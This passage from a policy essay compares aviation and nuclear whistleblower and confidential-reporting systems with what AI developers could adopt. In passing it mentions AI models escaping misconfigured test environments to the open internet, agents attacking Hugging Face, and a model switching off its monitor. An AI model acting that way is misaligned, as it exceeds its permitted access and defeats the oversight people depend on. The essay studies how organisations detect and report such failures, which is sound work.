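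In December 2020, Congress extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, whose workers it had not clearly covered before. By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In 2018, before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, had urged the head of the programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on flight-control software, so a halt might not have prevented them, but Pierson had taken a serious warning to the right person and it changed very little.

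John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017. He alleged that managers had pressured him not to document defects and had damaged his career when he persisted. Boeing denied retaliating. The Labor Department's investigators sided with the company, and Barnett appealed. He killed himself in March 2024, during a week when lawyers were questioning him for the case. No judge had ruled on his complaint after seven years, and whatever its merits, a process that slow is little help to someone who needs a job.

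In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that his managers had told him to keep quiet about gaps in the fuselage of the 787 and then moved him to another programme. Boeing replied that the aircraft was safe and that the company forbids retaliation. Two months earlier, an expert panel that Congress had ordered found that Boeing employees doubted whether the company's reporting channels would protect them.

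The FAA said it received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in 2023, and 126 in roughly the first five months of 2024. In January 2024 a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA, Congress and the press were suddenly paying attention. The law had not changed between the two periods. Workers may also have looked harder for defects after the accident, but the jump still suggests that legal protection brings in few reports until people believe somebody will act on them.

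### Why confidential reporting did not fix Boeing

A Boeing engineer, like anyone else, can write to NASA about aviation safety. NASA would remove her name and identifying details and report the hazard to an organisation that could correct it, which might be Boeing. Reporting the hazard was enough at Los Angeles airport because nobody wanted a confusing marking. But Boeing's managers already knew what Pierson and Salehpour thought. They either disagreed or judged that acting would cost too much, and an anonymous report of the same concerns would have been easier to ignore.

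Removing names from reports also removes evidence. An engineer who wants to prove that managers ignored her needs dated messages that show who knew what. NASA destroys original reports so that nobody can use them as evidence. This makes sense when the reporter is the one at risk of punishment, but it would work poorly for investigating her managers.

The tester is like the inspector, because she has nothing to confess and her employer already has the three runs. Other AI staff, such as the engineers who set up tests like the misconfigured ones at Anthropic, are more like the pilot, because they need to be able to admit an error quickly without losing their jobs.

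### What AI developers could copy

| Aviation practice | What AI developers could do now | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient with no power to punish | Jointly fund a nonprofit to collect reports | A regulator that promises not to seize its files |
| Removing names and destroying originals | Adopt the same procedure | Enough staff for a reporter to hide among |
| No penalty for honest mistakes reported within 10 days | Promise not to discipline staff who report in time | A regulator that can waive legal penalties as well |
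| A staff representative on the committee that judges reports | Let safety staff elect one | Unions that can withdraw if the company breaks its word |
| Alerts to other operators | Warn each other about failed safeguards | A neutral body that all of them trust |
| A public database that reveals trends | Publish anonymised accounts of failures | Many companies doing nearly the same thing |

The promise not to punish honest mistakes would be the easiest to adopt. A developer could announce that it won't discipline an engineer for an inadvertent error in a test if she reports it within 10 days, with exceptions for recklessness and concealment. The developer would give up very little, since it would rather know about the error. It should also let an employee keep a dated receipt, like NASA's strip, so that she can prove when she reported without relying on the company's records.

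Sharing alerts could have the largest benefit. If Anthropic had noticed its models' first breaches before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a shared alert could have prompted OpenAI to check its test environments. An alert such as "A model reached the open internet through a misconfigured test" is enough for another developer to look for the same fault, and it doesn't name the company or describe the model.

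Anonymity is much harder to copy. Thousands of pilots might have noticed a confusing taxiway, but very few people could have read the tester's write-up. There are also so few frontier developers that rivals who follow each other's work closely may recognize a company even if its name is left out. A joint system would have to describe failures in general terms or wait until several companies had reported something similar. Either would protect reporters but make the reports less useful to anyone trying to fix the problem quickly.

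Airlines also fly similar aircraft to the same airports under the same rules, so 50 reports about one approach can reveal a bad chart. AI models, however, change every few months, and two developers may use quite different safeguards. Reports from AI developers would probably reveal common failures in testing and security sooner than the reason a particular model switched off its monitor.

None of these practices would get the tester an answer about the missing runs, because she needs someone who can overrule her managers. Whoever runs an AI version of NASA's system should therefore say clearly that it handles mistakes and hazards, and refer complaints about managers to a regulator.

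## How nuclear regulators handle staff complaints and confidential reviews

American nuclear workers can take a complaint about their managers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses the country's nuclear power plants. The NRC looks into the technical problem and, separately, any punishment of the worker who reported it. It also checks whether staff at each plant are afraid to speak up, which no American agency does for AI developers.

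### From a complaint to an answer

Suppose the safety tester worked at a nuclear plant instead. An alarm failed in 3 of her 100 tests, and the plant left the failures out of a report to the NRC. The agency encourages workers to tell their employer first but doesn't require it, so she could go straight to any NRC employee. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* describes what would happen next:

1. The employee passes her complaint to an allegation coordinator, who convenes a review board.
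2. The board chooses a response. It can send inspectors, open an investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the plant to look into it, or do nothing. If the danger is immediate, the NRC asks the plant to investigate and fix it at once.
3. The NRC aims to finish within six months, unless the problem is complex or involves deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation. If it needs longer, it updates her.
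4. It tells her what it concluded.

Asking the plant to investigate itself may sound naive, but the NRC has inspectors stationed at the plant who can check the answer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts anonymous complaints but prefers to know who sent them so that it can ask questions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. It generally withholds the name even from its own inspectors, but can release it if a court orders it to, or when necessary to protect the public or investigate deliberate wrongdoing.

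An employer may also guess who complained. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 leaves out figures for most small companies because they could more easily work out who it was. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with the tester's write-up.

### The separate inquiry into retaliation

A nuclear worker who is fired for making a report can bring two complaints about the dismissal. The first goes to the Labor Department under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which the department's workplace safety agency, OSHA, reproduces in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. She can ask for reinstatement, back pay and damages, and the burden of proof is much the same as in Senator Grassley's AI bill. She has 180 days to file, up from 30 before Congress amended the law in 1992, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization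 Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*.

The second complaint goes to the NRC, which bans the same retaliation under 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The NRC cannot get the worker her job back, but it can fine the employer or suspend or revoke its licence. The rule also bars employment agreements that would discourage a worker from giving safety information to the NRC or her employer. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 might have exposed a nuclear plant to a fine, even if the plant never enforced it.

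When a worker says her employer retaliated against her for raising a safety concern, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to tell the employer who she is before it can investigate. Before investigating, it may offer both sides mediation, and if they settle, it normally drops the inquiry. A settlement gets her a result sooner, but her colleagues may never learn whether a manager punished her for raising the concern.

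Section 211 also separates the safety problem from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation claim is pending, or treat the worker's loss of that claim as evidence that the hazard isn't real. AI companies and their critics would do well to follow the same rule. Much of the argument over OpenAI's October dismissals has been about the researchers' conduct, which has no bearing on whether new model designs are harder to monitor.

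### How often complaints succeed

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 the year before. Over five years it confirmed about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals. In 2024 the rates were 18% and 39%, though some materials cases were still open. A concern that the NRC can't confirm isn't necessarily false. One anonymous writer said that staff at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to speak, but gave too little detail to check.

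Claims of retaliation did much worse. Only 41% of those from reactor workers were strong enough on their face to justify an inquiry. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had confirmed no retaliation claims from 2024, although most of the stronger ones were still open. Of the stronger claims it had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation. The NRC gives no reasons for the withdrawals, but some workers may have found another job and others may have become discouraged. The two sides agreed to mediation in 8 of the 18 cases where the NRC offered it, and by mid-April only one case mediated in 2024 had settled.

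A nuclear worker therefore has a reasonable chance of getting a technical problem confirmed, but little chance of a quick ruling that her employer retaliated against her. The NRC's overall enforcement has been steady, unlike the SEC's. It took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These figures include actions over violations that inspectors found without a tip.

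### Measuring whether staff are afraid

In May 1996 the NRC published a policy on the "safety-conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise safety concerns with their employer or the NRC without fear of retaliation. A work environment is "chilled" if several people or a whole group believe that managers discourage such concerns, whatever the managers intended. The NRC can therefore act without proving that anyone retaliated. Outsiders have been unable to determine whether anyone at OpenAI did.

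The NRC starts by counting the allegations from people at each plant. In 2024, the median was three. The NRC looks more closely at a plant with two reactors if it has more than three times the median number of allegations. Two plants did that year, Saint Lucie in Florida with 20 and Quad Cities with 11.

Inspectors then interviewed 179 people at Quad Cities and concluded that workers were comfortable raising concerns, so the high count had been a false alarm. At Saint Lucie they interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. Most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers, and the inspectors blamed senior management's behaviour.

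A smaller inspection at Saint Lucie the same year had not found this problem. Its team spoke to 12 people from four other departments and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the company's internal programme for reporting them. An average for the whole plant could have hidden the fear in one department. A company-wide survey at an AI developer could likewise hide the worries of 50 safety researchers among the answers of thousands of contented salespeople and engineers.

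Follow-up inspections had found no new problems by March 2025. Allegations from all outside sources then fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The interviews make it more likely that conditions improved than that operators had stopped taking concerns to the NRC, though the fall alone could mean either.

When the NRC decides that a chilled work environment needs correcting, it typically sends the company a public "chilling effect letter" asking what the company will do about it. It sent none in 2024, even though it had confirmed that the work environment at Saint Lucie was chilled. The NRC may have thought the plant was already doing enough, but a letter would have shown the operators that the agency believed them.

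### Millstone

The NRC learned the importance of this at Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed a problem with how the oldest reactor, Millstone 1, was refuelled. Used fuel stays hot for years and has to be kept in a pool of cooling water. At each refuelling, the plant moved all of the reactor's fuel into the pool at once, which was more than its safety analysis assumed the cooling system would normally handle. It sometimes began 65 hours after shutdown, when it should have waited 250. Starting early shortened the outage and saved money.

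Galatis spent about two years trying to get his managers to fix this, then went to the NRC. NRC staff had known for years that the plant moved all the fuel and had not stopped the practice. In August 1995, Galatis and an advocacy group petitioned the agency to suspend the reactor's licence.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1995 | Millstone 1 shuts down for a planned refuelling |
| December 1995 | The NRC demands proof that the reactor complies with its licence before it restarts |
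| February 1996 | Millstone 2 shuts down |
| March 1996 | Time magazine puts Galatis's story on its cover; Millstone 3 shuts down at the end of the month |
| August 1996 | The NRC orders an independent check of the company's repairs |
| October 1996 | The NRC orders outside oversight of how the company treats staff who raise concerns |
| July 1998 | Millstone 3 restarts; the company decides to close Millstone 1 for good |
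| May 1999 | Millstone 2 restarts |

Two of the three reactors were already off when the Time story appeared, and the NRC had made its first demand three months earlier, though the story gets much of the credit for the shutdown. The coverage probably made it harder for the NRC to let the plant restart quickly, because it embarrassed both the agency and the company. Galatis's report to the NRC came first and achieved more, but only after the NRC had overlooked the same problem for years.

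A 1996 review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that managers at the Millstone nuclear plant had long been intolerant of dissent. That October, the NRC therefore ordered the company to hire NRC-approved outside consultants to monitor how it handled staff concerns. The consultants interviewed workers and reported their findings at public meetings. The NRC would not let a reactor restart until it was satisfied that staff could speak freely.

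The shutdown cost Northeast Utilities roughly $1 billion in repairs and replacement electricity. The NRC's fine, proposed in 1997, was $2.1 million, a record at the time. In 1999 the company also pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC about operators' training, and paid $10 million. The fines together came to little more than 1% of the cost of the outage, so a regulator that could only fine the company would have had far less influence over it.

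### Watts Bar

The NRC used a gentler method with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. On 4 January 2016 TVA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, received a complaint about a "chilled/hostile" environment among operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. His office investigated and told the NRC, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017). Someone had also approached the plant's employee concerns programme that month.

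The NRC sent its letter on 23 March after concluding that operators feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. It also suspected that people outside the control room were improperly directing the operators, as the NRC (2016) explained the next day. According to NewsChannel 5's *NRC Flags TVA Plant's 'Chilled' Work Environment*, the agency had found no serious safety problem at the plant. It acted because frightened operators might not report one if it arose.

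TVA had 30 days to produce a plan. It had to find the causes, check whether other departments had the same problem, and say how it would measure improvement. The NRC also asked how well TVA had carried out a 2009 order. TVA agreed in its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) that some operators feared retaliation and that managers had not listened to them properly. It promised an independent assessment. The team was independent of the managers at Watts Bar, but an executive from another TVA plant led it and most of its members worked for TVA.

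These efforts did not work quickly. Lochbaum's *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (2017) reports that nearly 13 months after the letter, a review for the inspector general found that TVA had not restored a proper safety culture. After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued an order that committed TVA to a long list of corrections. The NRC was still holding public meetings on TVA's progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

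TVA lost much less money than Northeast Utilities because the plant kept running. But operators who complained in January 2016 waited more than two years for changes that their managers had agreed were necessary within four months.

### Confidential reviews by other plants

The nuclear industry also has a safety system that relies on secrecy. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other plants, to observe each plant and question its employees. It then gives the plant a rating. The public never sees the ratings, but the chief executives of other nuclear companies do, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums, so a bad rating is embarrassing and expensive.

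INPO also writes reports on accidents and near misses, using candid comments from plant workers. It gave these reports to the NRC on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the case lasted eight years.

The NRC could have forced the plants to hand over the reports, but the trial judge thought it better for the agency to receive them voluntarily, because compelled reports would be less candid, accurate and prompt. Appeal judges twice sent the case back for better evidence. In 1991 they asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO, which is the evidence the candour argument needs.

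The full D.C. Circuit then threw out that decision, which made the testimony unnecessary. It ruled seven to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) that commercial information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider wouldn't normally release it to the public. The NRC no longer had to show that disclosure would do any harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993). In a different case in 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that even companies required to supply information need not prove that its release would cause substantial competitive harm.

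Supporters of secrecy argue, as AI developers do, that people are more candid when their accounts stay confidential. They add that nuclear plants need honest accounts to learn from each other's mistakes. The NRC also benefits because it can read reports that it might otherwise have to demand one at a time. Denmark's experience with aviation reports suggests that the argument is reasonable, but the 1992 ruling provides no evidence that nuclear workers would have stopped talking if the reports had been made public.

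Critics object that people living near a plant cannot find out what the industry knows about it. They also point out that an agency can avoid public scrutiny by accepting voluntary submissions of information it could legally demand. The court answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that would make the most information public. That may be legally correct, but it still leaves nearby residents without the information.

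Private criticism can also fail to change anything. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC learned in 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO's warnings to the owner's board helped force out senior executives only after the shutdown. INPO's confidential reviews are easier to defend because the NRC also inspects every plant and publishes most of its findings. If AI developers reviewed each other in secret without such a regulator, the public would have to trust the reviewers completely.

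### What AI developers could adopt

Millstone could not run without the NRC's consent, so the agency could keep it shut without winning a lawsuit. No American agency has comparable control over the training or release of AI models. Licences probably also encourage companies to report violations themselves. In 2024, nuclear companies reported 48% of the suspected deliberate violations that the NRC recorded.

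The NRC's resident inspectors work for the government and have offices at nuclear plants. METR's six staff at Anthropic have comparable access, but Anthropic chose them. AI also has no regulator responsible for workers' freedom to speak. California's Attorney General can receive employees' reports, but nobody is responsible for finding out whether employees are too afraid to make them.

Developers could copy the interviews at Saint Lucie without any new law. Two assessors could interview 75 employees for an hour each in about a week. They could publish the percentage of employees in each large department who would take a safety concern to their manager, without revealing trade secrets or identifying anyone. The assessors should choose whom to interview, because the results would be hard to trust under OpenAI's current terms, which let the company approve the employees Apollo may talk to.

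Legislators could follow the Millstone order by letting a state attorney general approve or reject the assessor a developer picks. They could also copy an NRC rule that information from a plant must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". That rule would help the tester, because leaving out a failed test can make a report incomplete even if every sentence in it is true.

A second NRC rule gives plants two working days to report information that they have identified as having a significant implication for public safety. Legislators should change this rule before using it for AI. A company breaks it only if it has recognised that the information is significant, which gives managers a reason to avoid examining it closely. A deadline adapted from the carmakers' rule, starting when a safeguard fails a test, would avoid this problem.

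AI developers could also set up their own version of INPO, but they have more to lose from it. Most of the power companies that founded INPO had regional monopolies, so they were unlikely to lose customers by letting another utility's engineers visit. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so either could lose business if the other's reviewers learned how its models are designed. Reviews could begin with subjects that reveal little about model design, such as how quickly staff respond when a monitor raises an alert.

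Voluntary measures will work best at companies whose leaders want to hear bad news. When reviewers found that TVA had not fixed the problem at Watts Bar, the NRC could turn TVA's promises into a binding order. An assessor who found a similar failure at an AI developer could publish the finding if the contract allowed it, but could not make the company fix the problem.
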